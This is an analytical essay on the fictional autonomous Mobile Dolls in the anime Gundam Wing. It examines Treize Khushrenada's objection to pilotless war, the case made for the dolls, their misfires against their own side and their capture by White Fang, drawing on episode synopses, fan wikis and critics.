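# Gundam Wing's Mobile Dolls and the ethics of war without human pilots

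## The series, its war and how Mobile Dolls work

*Mobile Suit Gundam Wing* is a 49-episode Japanese animated television series from the studio Sunrise about a war between Earth and the space colonies around it. Soldiers on all sides fight in mobile suits, large humanoid war machines that a pilot normally controls from a cockpit. About a third of the way through the story OZ, the elite military organisation that has by then taken power on Earth, starts to deploy Mobile Dolls, which are mobile suits controlled by a computer program instead of a pilot. OZ's own commander, Treize Khushrenada, gives up his post rather than accept them, and much of the remaining plot is about how they affect the people who own them and the people who have to fight them.

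TV Asahi broadcast the series in Japan from 7 April 1995 to 29 March 1996. It belongs to the long-running Gundam franchise, created by the director Yoshiyuki Tomino, but it has its own timeline, the After Colony calendar, and newcomers can follow it without having seen any other Gundam series. It did fairly well in Japan and better in the United States, where Cartoon Network began to show it on 6 March 2000. According to Anime News Network's *Mobile Suit Gundam* (2025), no Gundam series had been on American television before. After midnight, Cartoon Network showed a version that kept the blood and the word "kill", but its afternoon version cut the blood and changed "kill" to "destroy", which matters in a story about who or what should do the killing.

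### Production and authorship

Katsuyuki Sumizawa was the main writer, though several other people wrote individual scripts. Hideyuki Tomioka, the executive producer, told Ramee and Bertschy in *Gundam Wing Executive Producer Hideyuki Tomioka* that the sponsor, the toy company Bandai, wanted five new mobile suits spectacular enough to sell as merchandise and gave no direction on the plot. Sumizawa also remembers an order for a team of five. In Ani-Gamers' *A Glimpse into Anime Screenwriting with Gundam Wing's Katsuyuki Sumizawa*, he adds that the director, Masashi Ikeda, believed in repeating whatever had succeeded in earlier Gundam series. Tomioka gave Ikeda tapes of everything since the first series, and Ikeda probably spent about a month watching them while he worked out the structure of the story.

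Ikeda directed episodes 1 to 26, and Shinji Takamatsu directed the rest without a credit. In a 2002 interview, available in English in Gundam Unofficial's *Gundam Great Complete Works Part II*, Takamatsu recalls that the producer Masuo Ueda called him in and told him that Ikeda was gone and half a year of the show remained. The staff were only halfway through checking the storyboards for the following week's recording session. Takamatsu was directing another series at the time and did both. Episodes 27 and 28 consist largely of recaps, and the interview's translator is inclined to see them as stalling.

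The date of the handover matters when attributing a view of Mobile Dolls to the series as a whole. Treize resigns in episode 25, and *Quatre VS Heero* (Seow, 2025) credits Ikeda with that episode's script and storyboard. His protest is therefore about as close to a single author's work as a weekly series allows. A different director oversaw most of what the dolls do afterwards, including the final battle. The break may be less sharp than it looks, because the writers spent a week together at the start planning the characters, the machines and the first 40 episodes. Those episodes include the dolls' arrival, Treize's resignation and the rebels' capture of the dolls, but it is unknown how much of this was already in the outline.

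It is also not known where the idea of the Mobile Dolls came from. In these interviews, Tomioka, Ueda, Takamatsu and Sumizawa talk about sponsors, schedules, handsome boys and female fans, but none of them mentions the dolls. Fans have read the dolls as a comment on automated warfare, which is reasonable, but no statement from a creator supports it.

### The war and the people in it

The story begins in After Colony 195. The nations of Earth have joined in the United Earth Sphere Alliance, which controls the colonies by force. Five scientists who once worked for OZ have each built a Gundam, an exceptionally strong mobile suit, and trained a teenage boy to pilot it. They send the five to Earth to attack OZ, which is still a branch of the Alliance's military. The pilots are Heero Yuy, Duo Maxwell, Trowa Barton, Quatre Raberba Winner and Chang Wufei. Wufei, who fights for a strict personal idea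 of justice, duels Treize in episode 8, loses, and has to live with having been spared.

In episode 7, OZ's aristocratic leader Treize and his adjutant Lady Une trick the Gundam pilots into an attack that kills the Alliance's pacifist leaders, and OZ overthrows the Alliance from within. The Romefeller Foundation, a body of European nobles, funds OZ. Its head, Duke Dermail, wants Mobile Dolls stationed in every country on Earth to keep order. OZ's chief engineer, Tubarov Bilmon, builds them for Dermail. Tubarov is a brilliant designer whom Seow (2025), in *Tubarov Bilmon*, describes as brutal in his personal dealings.

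Three more people link the factions. Zechs Merquise, an OZ officer and ace pilot, was born Milliardo Peacecraft, a member of the royal family of the Sanc Kingdom, a pacifist country that the Alliance had taken over. His sister, Relena Peacecraft, grew up as the daughter of an Alliance minister without knowing any of this. She later leads the restored kingdom and preaches total pacifism, the doctrine that nations should give up all weapons and settle their disputes by talking. Dorothy Catalonia, Dermail's granddaughter, comes to the Sanc Kingdom as a student. She longs for the thrill of war, so she argues with Relena.

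After Treize resigns, soldiers loyal to him form the Treize Faction and take up arms against the Romefeller Foundation, which sends its dolls against them and then against the Sanc Kingdom. Relena dissolves the kingdom in episode 36 to save its people. Meanwhile White Fang, a revolutionary army from the colonies, captures the dolls' factory on the Moon and uses dolls in its own revolt. Zechs accepts an offer to lead White Fang, goes back to the name Milliardo, and declares war on Earth. Treize returns to command Earth's forces against him.

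### How the dolls work on screen

The first model to appear is the Taurus, in episode 17. Seow (2025), in *Betrayed by Home, Far Away*, a synopsis on the fan site MechaBay, reports the narrator's explanation: these are mobile suits with programmed commands. They chase the last Alliance troops, who are piloting the common Leo suit, out of a colony. Later in the episode a group of dolls clears a large field of space mines, the kind of work for which few people would miss the pilot. (Seow's synopses draw on the fan-edited Gundam Wiki. They are decent evidence for what happens in a scene and poor evidence for the exact words of a line.)

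Episode 19 best shows how a doll finds its target. In *Assault on Barge*, Seow (2025) recounts an escape in which Heero and Duo, hunted by Taurus dolls, turn the machines against their owner, OZ. Heero sends out an empty Leo. The dolls attack it, then target OZ's Leos inside the colony. When he fires at the dolls, they register the astro-suit, or spacesuit, as a target too. OZ's own soldiers are wearing astro-suits, so the dolls kill them.

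The rule behind this can only be inferred, but a simple one fits both halves of the scene. A doll sorts what it detects by type, and once it classifies one object as hostile, it treats every object of that type as hostile. If so, the dolls can't reliably tell friend from foe within a type, and nobody ordered them to shoot the OZ soldiers. Someone launched the dolls to catch two fugitives, and their program would have classified the soldiers as targets based on what it detected.

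The Virgo, which replaces the Taurus as the main model, first appears in episode 25, just after Dermail announces that the dolls will go into mass production. Its shield sets it apart. In episode 26, Treize's supporters fly out in Aries suits to intercept carriers full of Virgos on their way to Earth. Seow (2025), in *The Eternal Flame of the Shooting Stars*, describes how the shields deflect every shot and the Virgos win easily.

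The shield, the dolls' best defence, came from the rebels' own engineers. OZ had captured the five scientists who built the Gundams, and in episode 18 Lady Une decides to make them design something stronger than their own machines (Seow, 2025, *Tallgeese Destroyed*). One result was a piloted suit, the Mercurius. According to MechaBay's *OZ-13MSX2 Mercurius*, it carried ten "planet defensors", small discs that generate a protective electromagnetic field, and OZ later built the same device into the Virgo.

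The dolls' success depends a good deal on their opponents. Ordinary pilots in ordinary suits lose to them nearly every time. Duo's Gundam also loses to Taurus dolls in episode 19, but it is not fit for combat in space, and the leader of the OZ force fires the shot that takes off its arm. When Duo and Wufei return in rebuilt Gundams in episode 25, they easily destroy the new Virgos. But the dolls can beat even the best pilots by outnumbering them. In episode 33, wave after wave of them overwhelms Heero while he defends Treize's base in Luxembourg.

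OZ's engineers seem to have understood this. In episode 26, an officer named Trant tests Heero against a simulated Mobile Doll to get data on pilots who can fight at the dolls' level. Late in the story, White Fang goes further and builds the most dangerous programs from recordings of human skill. Townsend, in *Gundam Wing (1995)*, describes two new dolls, rebuilt versions of the Mercurius and its sister suit, the Vayeate, loaded with combat data from Heero and Trowa.

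People also choose the enemy, the place and the time. An OZ officer, Nichol, leads the group of Tauruses that arrives at the space fortress Barge in episode 17. In episode 26, Dermail, at his headquarters, orders more dolls to Earth, and Tubarov dispatches them from the Moon. People leave the fighting itself to the dolls, including the choice of whom to shoot.

### What fan encyclopedias add

Fan reference works give a fuller and tidier account of the technology. According to MechaBay's *Mobile Doll System*, an artificial intelligence analyses the battlefield and engages targets using pre-programmed combat algorithms, without fear, fatigue or moral hesitation. The entry also states that Tubarov hoped to eliminate human casualties and that Dermail wanted an army that did not depend on potentially disloyal soldiers. Dermail's motive fits the plot well, given how many soldiers side with Treize,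 but neither motive appears in the episode synopses, where Dermail talks about order.

The encyclopedias are most useful on the hardware:

| Model | Pilot | Protection and weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taurus | Optional; the first suit in mass production with a built-in doll control system | No defensor shield; a laser gun that some units carry can pierce the Virgo II's |
| Virgo | None | Four planet defensors |
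| Virgo II | None | Eight planet defensors, a beam rifle and two beam sabres; extra thrusters for mobility |

These details come from MechaBay's entries *OZ-12SMS Taurus*, *OZ-02MD Virgo* and *WF-02MD Virgo II*, which also list weaknesses. Beam sabres, the energy swords that mobile suits carry, get past the defensors. The laser gun that pierces the defensors can overheat and explode, destroying the suit that fires it. The dolls' formations are also predictable, which a skilled pilot can exploit.

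These works are less reliable about the story itself, and where they disagree with an episode, the episode is authoritative. MechaBay lists Tubarov's fate after the war as unknown, although he dies in episode 37, when Wufei attacks the lunar base. The site also contradicts itself about the Sanc Kingdom. One entry presents the kingdom's fall as proof that automated forces work, but according to the Virgo entry, ace pilots fought effectively against the dolls there. Both could seem true because, in episode 36, Heero was still destroying dolls when Relena gave up the country to spare its people.

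After White Fang captured the dolls, it linked them to a control room aboard its battleship, Libra. The person in that room was Dorothy, who, according to MechaBay, relayed orders to the dolls under the influence of the ZERO System and made them much more effective. The ZERO System is a computer that sharpens a pilot's skill but can overwhelm the pilot's will.

### Remote control and autonomy

A remotely piloted drone has a pilot elsewhere who watches through its cameras and decides when to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. OZ's Mobile Dolls are autonomous in this sense, as the incident with the soldiers in astro-suits showed. White Fang's dolls fall between the two, because Dorothy directs the fleet as a whole but can hardly be aiming every gun herself.

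## Treize Khushrenada's objection to Mobile Dolls

Treize objects to Mobile Dolls in two scenes, attacking them in episode 18 and resigning over them in episode 25. He cares about what happens to war when one side no longer has to send anyone to fight, and in neither scene does he seem worried that a doll might shoot the wrong person.

### From the demonstration to the resignation

In episode 18, the leaders of the Romefeller Foundation gather to watch Tubarov demonstrate the dolls. Treize arrives in a Leo, OZ's ordinary mass-produced suit, and attacks. As Seow recounts the scene, Tubarov orders Treize killed, and Treize in response tells the OZ soldiers to kill Tubarov. Treize destroys the dolls, withdraws his order and tells Tubarov to value human life.

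Treize's order to kill Tubarov seems to be part of the lesson. Until then, Tubarov had been running a fight in which he was in no danger. The order puts him in a pilot's position, with his life depending on other people's decisions. This is an interpretation, but it would explain why Treize tells him to "value human life" just after threatening to have him killed.

Treize's objection to Mobile Dolls would be odd as a plea to save lives, since he sacrifices pilots to give his friend Zechs a dignified exit. In the same episode, Zechs is under arrest and refuses to keep fighting for Romefeller, and Treize asks him to "die" heroically for OZ. Former Alliance soldiers hoping to win Romefeller's favour then come to kill Zechs in seventy mobile suits, and he destroys them all, along with their carrier. According to the Gundam Wiki's *Treize Khushrenada*, Treize arranged this battle so that Zechs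 could escape a court-martial.

In episode 25, Dermail announces his plan to garrison every country with Mobile Dolls. Treize tells the assembled nobles that he cannot support the plan because, in Seow's paraphrase, the dolls are soulless weapons that ignore the importance of human life. He resigns as head of OZ, and Dermail confines him to Romefeller's headquarters.

An essay on the animation site The Dot and Line quotes parts of Treize's speech. "What mankind needs is not absolute victory, but a certain demeanor in fighting," he says, and he concludes, "I'm telling you I want to be a loser." These are apparently the words of the English dub, and the Japanese may differ slightly in meaning, so a single word such as "demeanor" is weak evidence. English versions of the series also sometimes differ from each other. *Episode Commentaries* (Sol 1056, 2005) compares the official translation of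 episode 14 with an amateur one, and a line of Trowa's is a statement in the first and a question in the second. The "loser" line is more reliable because it fits Treize's next action, leaving the winning side.

The essay also supports its claim that Treize prizes bloodshed by quoting his remark that he used to think the colonists' ideals, including their pacifism, were "just pitiful complaints" that came from ignorance of tradition. But people usually say "I used to think" to introduce a change of mind. If Treize means it that way, he is telling a room of aristocrats that he was wrong to despise pacifists, and the remark is poor evidence that he prizes bloodshed.

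### The argument, step by step

Treize never sets his view out formally. A reconstruction that fits both scenes goes like this:

1. Fighting has worth only when the fighter stakes his own life on it.
2. A side that fights with Mobile Dolls stakes nobody's life.
3. So that side's fighting has no worth.
4. A victory is worth only as much as the fighting that won it.
5. So a victory won with Mobile Dolls is worth nothing.

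This helps explain why Treize would want to be a loser. Someone who risks his life and loses has at least done something of worth, which the owner of a victorious doll army has not. It also helps explain why he speaks of "the importance of human life" even though he readily sends people to their deaths. He seems to mean that a life is the most serious thing a person can risk, and that the dolls let their owners fight without risking anything serious.

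The first premise combines two ideas that usually go together: the fighter's attitude and the danger he faces. In the speech, as quoted, Treize talks about attitude, and "soulless" also suggests it, since a doll has no attitude to anything. Neither phrase mentions danger. That emphasis comes from how he behaves and from accounts of his wider philosophy, such as the Gundam Wiki's statement that he thinks humanity evolves only by fighting and shedding its own blood. Someone who steers an armed machine from a safe room could bring courtesy, hatred or regret to the fight, but would risk nothing. The quoted lines don't settle what Treize would think of such a pilot, but he probably wouldn't think much of him, since Treize himself climbs into a Leo to make his point.

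The fourth premise is the hardest to accept. People have many reasons to care about a victory besides how it was won. A town freed from an occupying army is free whether or not anyone was brave. To keep the premise, Treize has to treat fighting as valuable in itself.

Sol 1056 sees that attitude throughout the Romefeller circle as early as episode 14, where war is both an end in itself and a game. The commentary also cites a remark by Noin, an officer close to Zechs, that OZ wants to stay at war because Treize has strength only when leading an army. If she is right, Treize has a reason to dislike the dolls that has little to do with honour, because his power comes from soldiers who adore him and Dermail is about to make soldiers unnecessary.

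Treize's argument against the dolls doesn't mention the people they kill. It would apply equally if the dolls never made a mistake, and it gives no grounds for objecting to a pilot who bravely risks his life while massacring civilians.

### Whether the cost in lives restrains rulers

Fans often credit Treize with a different argument, that rulers hesitate to start wars because their own people will die, and that dolls would remove this hesitation. MechaBay lists this among the system's moral problems and says that dolls made warfare "too easy" according to Treize's philosophy. The site puts the phrase in quotation marks but names no episode. The idea doesn't appear in Seow's synopses of the two scenes or in the lines The Dot and Line quotes. Treize may say something like it elsewhere, but on this evidence it is safer to attribute the argument to fans.

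The fans' argument is arguably better than Treize's. A pacifist could accept it, because it depends only on a prediction about how rulers behave, not on a belief that fighting is noble. It also treats soldiers' deaths as simply bad, and useful only because rulers want to avoid them, whereas Treize thinks the risk of death gives a battle its worth.

The prospect of dead soldiers did not restrain Treize himself, which weakens the argument that it restrains leaders. He brought OZ to power with piloted suits. Along the way, he had Lady Une assassinate Relena's adoptive father, who was pressing for peace with the colonies, and tricked the Gundam pilots into killing the Alliance's pacifist leaders. One could reply that the restraint comes from the soldiers, who may refuse to die for a bad cause, and that Treize escapes it only because his men are so devoted to him. That reply would save the argument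 for most rulers, but it also means that a charismatic enough commander can avoid the restraint without machines.

### The Romefeller Foundation's case for the dolls

The strongest case for the dolls begins with the OZ soldiers they spare. When an enemy shoots down a Virgo, nobody on Romefeller's side dies, which is a benefit whatever Tubarov's motives were. Tubarov could therefore claim to value human life, in the ordinary sense, more than Treize, who lectured him about it.

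The dolls also win battles. In episode 33, *The Lonely Battlefield*, Romefeller's doll offensive, Operation Nova, is getting results, and Virgos easily demolish the Treize Faction's piloted suits (synopsis in Seow, 2025). A defender of the dolls could add that a short, one-sided war may kill fewer people in total than a long, even one.

Treize's own career supports Dermail's case for Mobile Dolls, because it shows that human soldiers can be disloyal to their rulers. OZ took power by betraying the Alliance it served. At the demonstration, Treize could order soldiers to kill the Foundation's chief engineer and expect them to obey. After he resigns, some of OZ's troops take up arms against Romefeller in his name. A ruler in Dermail's position might reasonably conclude that he needs an army that a charismatic officer can't turn against him.

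Dermail wanted order long before he had the dolls. In episode 14, in the amateur translation that Sol 1056 quotes, he complains that the old government refused the responsibility of ruling, and says that "ruling will keep a peaceful society". Treize agrees with him on the same occasion. In the official version, he calls rule "a way to keep ambitions under control" and says humanity needs a system "over and above God's". Treize has therefore already accepted that somebody should rule the world when the two men fall out over how to do it eleven episodes later.

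The claim about loyalty is the weakest part of Romefeller's case, because the people who control the dolls still have loyalties of their own. In the episode in which Treize resigns, Tubarov cuts communications with Barge, OZ's own space fortress, and sends Taurus dolls to attack it. White Fang later captures the factory and gets an army with it. A rebel has to win over human soldiers, which takes time and may fail, but anyone who seizes the controls of a doll army has all of it at once. The claim about casualties is also incomplete, because it covers only deaths on Romefeller's side.

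### The final battle and the count of the dead

Treize gets to fight by his own rules when he returns to command Earth's forces against White Fang, which by then owns the dolls. According to the Gundam Wiki, he assembles his troops at a resource satellite, leads them towards the battleship Libra and then orders them to stop. He flies ahead alone and challenges Zechs, now White Fang's leader under the name Milliardo, to a duel that will decide the future of Earth and the colonies.

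This is Treize's position at its most attractive. If fighting has worth only when the fighter risks his life, the two leaders should fight each other, and at most two people would die. But Milliardo has had enough of Treize's old-fashioned nobility and orders Libra's cannon to fire on him. Lady Une, who has just woken from a coma, arrives in the Wing Gundam and saves Treize.

Without a willing opponent for a duel, Treize falls back on an ordinary battle. He shoots down many dolls himself, and his pilots fight machines that White Fang can lose without losing anyone. His principle gives him no reason to spare his pilots this fight. By his premises, the Earth pilots fight worthily even when they die, and only the side that sent the dolls is at fault.

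During the battle in episode 48, Wufei finds Treize and they fight the rematch Treize promised after their first duel. Wufei accuses him of looking down on people and fighting only for his ego, and demands to know how many have died for him. "As of yesterday, 99,822 people," Treize replies, as quoted in The Dot and Line.

Accounts of Treize's manner differ. The Dot and Line describes him as dispassionate, calm and resigned. The Gundam Wiki says he expresses regret for deaths he considers sad but necessary, and MechaBay says he regrets each one while insisting that none was in vain. MechaBay draws on the wiki elsewhere, so its agreement adds little. It is also unclear whom he is counting. The Dot and Line takes the figure to mean soldiers he sent to their deaths, which would exclude everyone those soldiers killed. The wiki treats it as a running total of the war's casualties.

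The number answers part of Wufei's charge. A man who simply looked down on his followers would hardly keep an exact count of their deaths, and according to the wiki, Treize remembers their names as well. But the count doesn't answer the accusation that they died for his ego. If anything, it makes that accusation worse, because Treize can't claim he had lost track of the deaths his plans were causing. He knew the figure the day before and went into battle anyway, and by saying "as of yesterday" he concedes that it is already out of date.

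The count also shows the strongest argument that can fairly be made for human armies on Treize's terms. A commander who sends people to fight has deaths on his own side to remember, and perhaps to answer for, as Wufei makes Treize do. Under Dermail's plan, he would not even have been asked to answer for them. Still, remembering the dead did not help them, and it did not stop Treize from causing more deaths.

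The duel ends when Wufei's Gundam drives its beam trident through Treize's cockpit. MechaBay states that Treize deliberately exposed himself to the blow, and Wufei believes this too. In the sequel, *Endless Waltz*, Wufei is still angry that Treize "ran away" with the victory, and he joins a new army partly for that reason. But according to the Gundam Wiki, the *Endless Waltz* novel reveals that Wufei was mistaken and Treize was seriously trying to kill him.

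If Treize meant to lose, he staged his death and denied Wufei the kind of honest contest that Treize had praised throughout the series. If he was trying to win, he risked his life in a fight and lost, which is consistent with what he told the nobles in episode 25. The novel came later, so it can't establish what viewers of the original broadcast were supposed to think.

### Critics of Treize

The Dot and Line assumes that Treize staged his death and calls it one more manipulation. The essay argues that his charm covered years of backstabbing in pursuit of power, and that he chose to become a united humanity's martyr when he could no longer lead it. Even the colours of his last mobile suit evoke his blue uniform. The essay presents him as monstrous and notes that his death did not end war, since fighting resumes in *Endless Waltz*.

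Although attacking a man's character is usually a bad way to answer his argument, the essay's attack on Treize has some force because his argument is about how people should conduct themselves in a fight, and he offers himself as the example. Tricking five teenagers into killing a peace delegation is hard to describe as a fine demeanour. But the essay does little to rebut his objection to the dolls, because Dermail's machines might be as bad as he thinks, however badly he has behaved.

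Love Thy Nerd's *The Cost of War in Mobile Suit Gundam Wing* faults Treize for romanticising war, but also worries that the unmanned suits feed "an almost psychotic disconnect" in the people who program them. This concern is about the effect on users' minds rather than the worth of the victory, which is Treize's concern, and it doesn't require anyone to think that dying in battle is beautiful.

Alyssa Gonzalez, a writer quoted by The Dot and Line, criticizes the kind of peace that Treize wants. Gonzalez contrasts negative peace, the mere absence of fighting, with "a positive peace that flows from genuine justice", and puts both Treize and the pacifist Relena on the negative side. A garrison of machines in every country would be the purest form of negative peace, and Treize is right to recoil from it. Yet the quoted parts of his speech don't say what Earth owes the colonies after years of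 controlling them by force. A colonist with a grievance might reasonably want something other than the better way of fighting that Treize seeks.

### Treize and Japanese memory of the war

The series began the year Japan marked the fiftieth anniversary of the end of the Asia-Pacific War. In *Even if it Means Our Battles to Date are Meaningless*, Peterson (2020) reads the series as an exploration of memories of that war. Peterson identifies three narratives that have dominated Japanese memory since 1945, which present the Japanese as heroes, victims or perpetrators. He argues that popular media, including anime, often explore the grey areas between these narratives that public discourse avoids.

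Peterson's claim is about the whole series, but Treize is an obvious test case. His soldiers see him as a hero, Wufei sees him as a perpetrator, and Treize asks to be counted among the losers. Sol 1056's commentary is more direct and less forgiving. It reads the speeches about rule in episode 14 as a comment on Japan's reasons for going to war, with a nobility that believes its traditions will bring peace once it has imposed them on everyone else. It calls it brave to show this to a Japanese audience.

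Sol 1056 also notes that in the same episode, well before the resignation, Relena contrasts Treize, who sacrifices other people's lives to gain power, with Heero, who offers his own to protect others. Treize's first premise makes that distinction less clear, because it gives worth to the soldier who stakes his life, and a commander can use it to persuade soldiers to stake their lives for him.

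## What happens when Mobile Dolls are used

In episode 19, one episode after Treize wrecks Tubarov's demonstration, the dolls kill the soldiers who sent them out.

### How Heero turns the dolls on their owners

Heero breaks into an OZ base inside a colony to silence Duo, whom OZ has captured, but rescues him instead. According to Seow, during their escape Heero uses an empty Leo and then his own gunfire to make the Taurus dolls attack OZ's Leos and soldiers.

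The dolls are right to attack the empty Leo, because it really does come from the fugitives. They go wrong when they extend that judgment to every other Leo in the colony. A signal marking OZ's own suits as friendly would have prevented it. So would a person who had to approve each new type of target. The Tauruses seem to have had neither. Heero doesn't need access to their software. He guesses how they sort targets and puts the wrong thing in front of them, and when that works he does it again. (The second time is risky, since he is presumably wearing an astro-suit too.)

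The fan wiki TV Tropes identifies the people who die in the hangar as the dolls' controllers, while Seow calls them only OZ soldiers. If the wiki is right, the trick with the astro-suits killed the people best placed to stop the dolls.

Human soldiers in the series also hit their own side. In the same episode, Wufei attacks the fortress Barge, and Nichol orders its beam cannon to fire at him while OZ suits are in the way. The shot destroys one arm of Wufei's Gundam and several of OZ's own machines. In episode 39, an OZ unit mistakes Trowa, Quatre and Noin for members of White Fang and attacks them. So having a human pilot is no guarantee against killing the wrong people. But the dolls' mistake applied to everyone who fitted the type, whereas Nichol's order was for a single shot, and the OZ unit's mistake about three people didn't make it fire on its own comrades.

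### Operation Nova

A weakness that only someone like Heero can exploit doesn't matter much against ordinary opponents. Romefeller's offensive, Operation Nova, begins in episode 26. According to Townsend, it aims to eliminate the OZ soldiers still loyal to Treize.

In episode 33, as Seow recounts, Zechs tries to stop the dolls before they land. Flying the Tallgeese, the original prototype mobile suit, he destroys several carriers with a single attack. Tubarov orders the rest to ignore him and keep going. That would be a hard order to give if the carriers were full of soldiers, but Tubarov is losing machines that his factory can replace (although people may have been flying the carriers). Zechs wins every fight he is in, but enough carriers get through for their Virgos to overrun Treize's base in Luxembourg.

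In the same episode, dolls attack Relena's car as she leaves a meeting with Romefeller. The car hits a tree, badly injuring Pagan, who is travelling with her, and the dolls are about to kill Relena when Noin and Quatre arrive in two piloted Tauruses. TV Tropes treats this as an assassination attempt by Romefeller, which is plausible because Dermail has just decided to get rid of her country. Because the attackers are dolls, no pilot has to decide whether to fire on an unarmed girl or has the chance to refuse. Human pilots might not have refused, however. In episode 6, Lady Une sent ordinary suits to kill Relena at a school dance, and their pilots attacked the school.

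### Relena's total pacifism

Relena has no reason to prefer human pilots to Mobile Dolls, or the reverse, because total pacifism rules out war itself. At the meeting in Bremen, she tells the nobles that Romefeller should pursue peaceful aims. According to Townsend, Dermail invited her because her teaching had begun to spread inside Romefeller and he was looking for a way to eliminate the threat from the Sanc Kingdom.

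Dermail calls the Sanc Kingdom hypocritical and shows Relena pictures of Zechs attacking Mobile Dolls in the Tallgeese. Relena answers that Zechs can't be her brother Milliardo, who loves peace and would never use a mobile suit. She adds that Zechs has nothing to do with her country. Zechs is in fact Milliardo, as Noin had told her in episode 16. Her second answer is better, because a ruler isn't a hypocrite whenever a relative she doesn't command does something she condemns. But Dermail had some reason to connect Zechs to the kingdom, since Zechs had met Lady Une as an ambassador of the Sanc Kingdom in episode 22.

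He could have found better evidence inside the kingdom. In episode 31, OZ uses a Treize Faction unit hiding there as an excuse to invade, and Heero leads the counterattack. Relena then lets him and Noin form a small defence force of mobile suits. *From Wing to 00*, an undated essay by someone who watched the original Japanese broadcast, treats this guard as a serious contradiction, arguing that Relena claims to have no weapons while turning a blind eye to the troops who protect her. That description is too lenient, since she gave the force her permission.

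One could defend Relena as a politician who wants disarmament eventually and accepts a few guards until her neighbours agree to it. That's a sensible position, held by plenty of people who aren't pacifists, but it isn't total pacifism. Noin and Heero still fight on her behalf while she tells everyone else to stop fighting.

In episode 36 Relena suffers the consequences of her doctrine, dissolving her kingdom to save its people and becoming OZ's prisoner. Dermail has the territory, but he still lacks a symbol that could unite OZ. He had already ordered the giant battleship Libra built partly for that purpose, and he now realises that Relena might serve it too. She reluctantly becomes Romefeller's representative, and then its queen. She abolishes national borders and, in episode 40, calls on Romefeller to disarm, to a favourable response. Dermail dies trying to regain power in space. His dolls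 had beaten her country, but he still needed her to make people accept his rule, and that gave her the chance to take it from him. Treize removes her in the next episode, reasoning that peace now needs military force behind it.

According to *From Wing to 00*, many people criticised Relena's pacifism as hypocritical and deceptive while the series was on the air. The essayist expected the doctrine to collapse because the story had already shown its flaws, but the people of the world end up accepting it, and the essayist found a Gundam story in which pacifism wins new. Even so, the essayist thinks audiences accepted such idealism more easily in the 1990s than after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and compares it with the unarmed pacifism of Japan's Socialist Party, which was in government during the broadcast. This account is one person's memory, unsupported by surveys or reviews, so it is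 better evidence that viewers made the complaint than of how many did. The essay's chapter on the series never mentions Mobile Dolls.

### White Fang captures the dolls

While Dermail is recruiting Relena in episode 37, White Fang seizes the lunar base and the unfinished Libra. Lady Une had tried to seize the doll factory there in episode 25, when Tubarov turned his dolls on Barge. According to MechaBay, she reached the base with nine other Leos and ordered them to take over the production line. Tubarov shot her, and Romefeller kept the factory. So Romefeller had already been warned that whoever held the factory would control its doll army.

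White Fang soon uses that army against its former owner. In episode 41 it attacks Barge, OZ's last stronghold in space, and its Virgos defeat the Taurus dolls guarding the fortress, according to TV Tropes. This first stage of the battle may have spared people, as one might hope a war between dolls would. But Milliardo then destroys Barge with the beam sword of his Gundam, Epyon, presumably with much of the crew still aboard.

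The dolls' purpose changes too. Dermail wanted them to keep order on Earth. White Fang sets out to take space back from Romefeller, a cause with considerable merit after Earth had ruled the colonies by force for decades. Under Milliardo this becomes a war on Earth, and in episode 43 he fires Libra's cannon at the planet. *From Wing to 00* summarises his reasoning as fighting a war to force humanity to stop fighting wars. Human troops could have left at each of these changes, as some of OZ's did when Treize resigned. White Fang's human members could still leave, but the dolls would go on fighting without them.

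### The ZERO System

The best pilots can still beat the dolls, so Milliardo puts a person in charge of them, using a version of the ZERO System. Until then, the system had been a dangerous tool for pilots.

MechaBay's *ZERO System* describes a computer linked to the pilot's brain. It uses the suit's sensor data to calculate possible actions and their results, then feeds these straight into the pilot's mind. The pilot considers them and sends back mental commands. The predictions usually put victory first and leave out civilian deaths, harm to the pilot and the pilot's own morals, so any conscience has to come from the pilot. A pilot without the willpower to resist does what the computer proposes.

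That happens to nearly everyone who tries it:

| Pilot | Episode | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quatre | 24 | Grieving for his father, he starts destroying colonies |
| Heero | 26 | He takes the captive engineers for enemies and goes on a rampage inside the lunar base |
| Duo | 32 | He hallucinates copies of his Gundam destroying a colony, and wakes to find he has attacked the suits around him |
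| Trant | 32 | He loses his mind and dies |
| Wufei | 35 and 42 | He goes mad the first time; the second time he sees clearly whom to fight |
| Heero, in Epyon | 36 | He loses control and destroys even retreating enemies |
| Trowa | 43 | He nearly kills the colonists he came to free, then recovers his lost memory |

All these pilots are in the cockpit and in danger, as people who prefer human fighters usually want. Trowa still nearly kills the people he came to protect, much as the Tauruses killed OZ's soldiers in episode 19. The system is especially awkward for Treize because a pilot under its influence still risks his life but has lost the "demeanor in fighting" that Treize praised to the nobles. Yet Treize builds a version of the system into Epyon, which he gives to Heero in episode 34, after the dolls have overrun Luxembourg.

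The dolls are part of the reason anyone risks using the system. In episode 26, according to MechaBay's synopsis, the engineers warn Heero and Quatre that the system can warp a pilot's mind until he attacks his allies. One of them, Doctor J, then tells the boys that they must become perfect soldiers to defeat the dolls. Trant and Tubarov have a similar argument within OZ. Trant wants the new cockpit for OZ's own suits, while Tubarov believes only in dolls. Trant would keep the pilot, but a pilot who can't resist the system has little more control over the fighting than a doll does.

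The pilots still have one advantage, in that other people can get through to them. Nobody reasons with the Tauruses in episode 19, but Trowa and Heero bring Quatre back to his senses, although Trowa nearly dies in the process. Quatre later stops both Heero and Trowa.

### Dorothy's command and the recorded pilots

In episode 44, Milliardo adapts the ZERO System into a helmet that Dorothy uses to direct the dolls from inside Libra. She has the upper hand over the Gundam pilots until Quatre turns the battle around with a ZERO System that Heero has installed in his Gundam. Dorothy makes the dolls fight better, but she doesn't restrain them. Whether human control makes the dolls safer depends on who has it, and White Fang gives it to her. In TV Tropes' interpretation, she believes, like Treize, that the world needs a great war to learn how bad fighting is.

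While Dorothy directs the dolls, she is much safer than the pilots they attack. But in episode 48 she fights Quatre with a sword aboard Libra, still trying to convince him that people will understand peace only through war.

White Fang also copies pilots' skills so that it can use them without the pilots' cooperation. In episode 45, as Townsend recounts, Dorothy shows Relena the Mercurius and Vayeate dolls, which run on Heero's and Trowa's combat data. Hilde Schbeiker, a friend of Duo's who has sneaked aboard to steal information, overhears them. When she escapes, the two dolls nearly kill her before Duo arrives, in an attack that Heero and Trowa would hardly have agreed to make.

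### Disarmament and the lost factory

According to MechaBay, the new Earth Sphere Unified Nation adopts total pacifism after the war, dismantles its mobile suits, including the dolls, and bans their use. In the sequel *Endless Waltz*, set a year later, the narrator of the English dub says that "battle weapons no longer exist" in the Earth Sphere. Within days, an army captures the government's seat in Brussels. The army's nominal leader is Treize's young daughter Mariemaia, but her grandfather Dekim Barton is in control.

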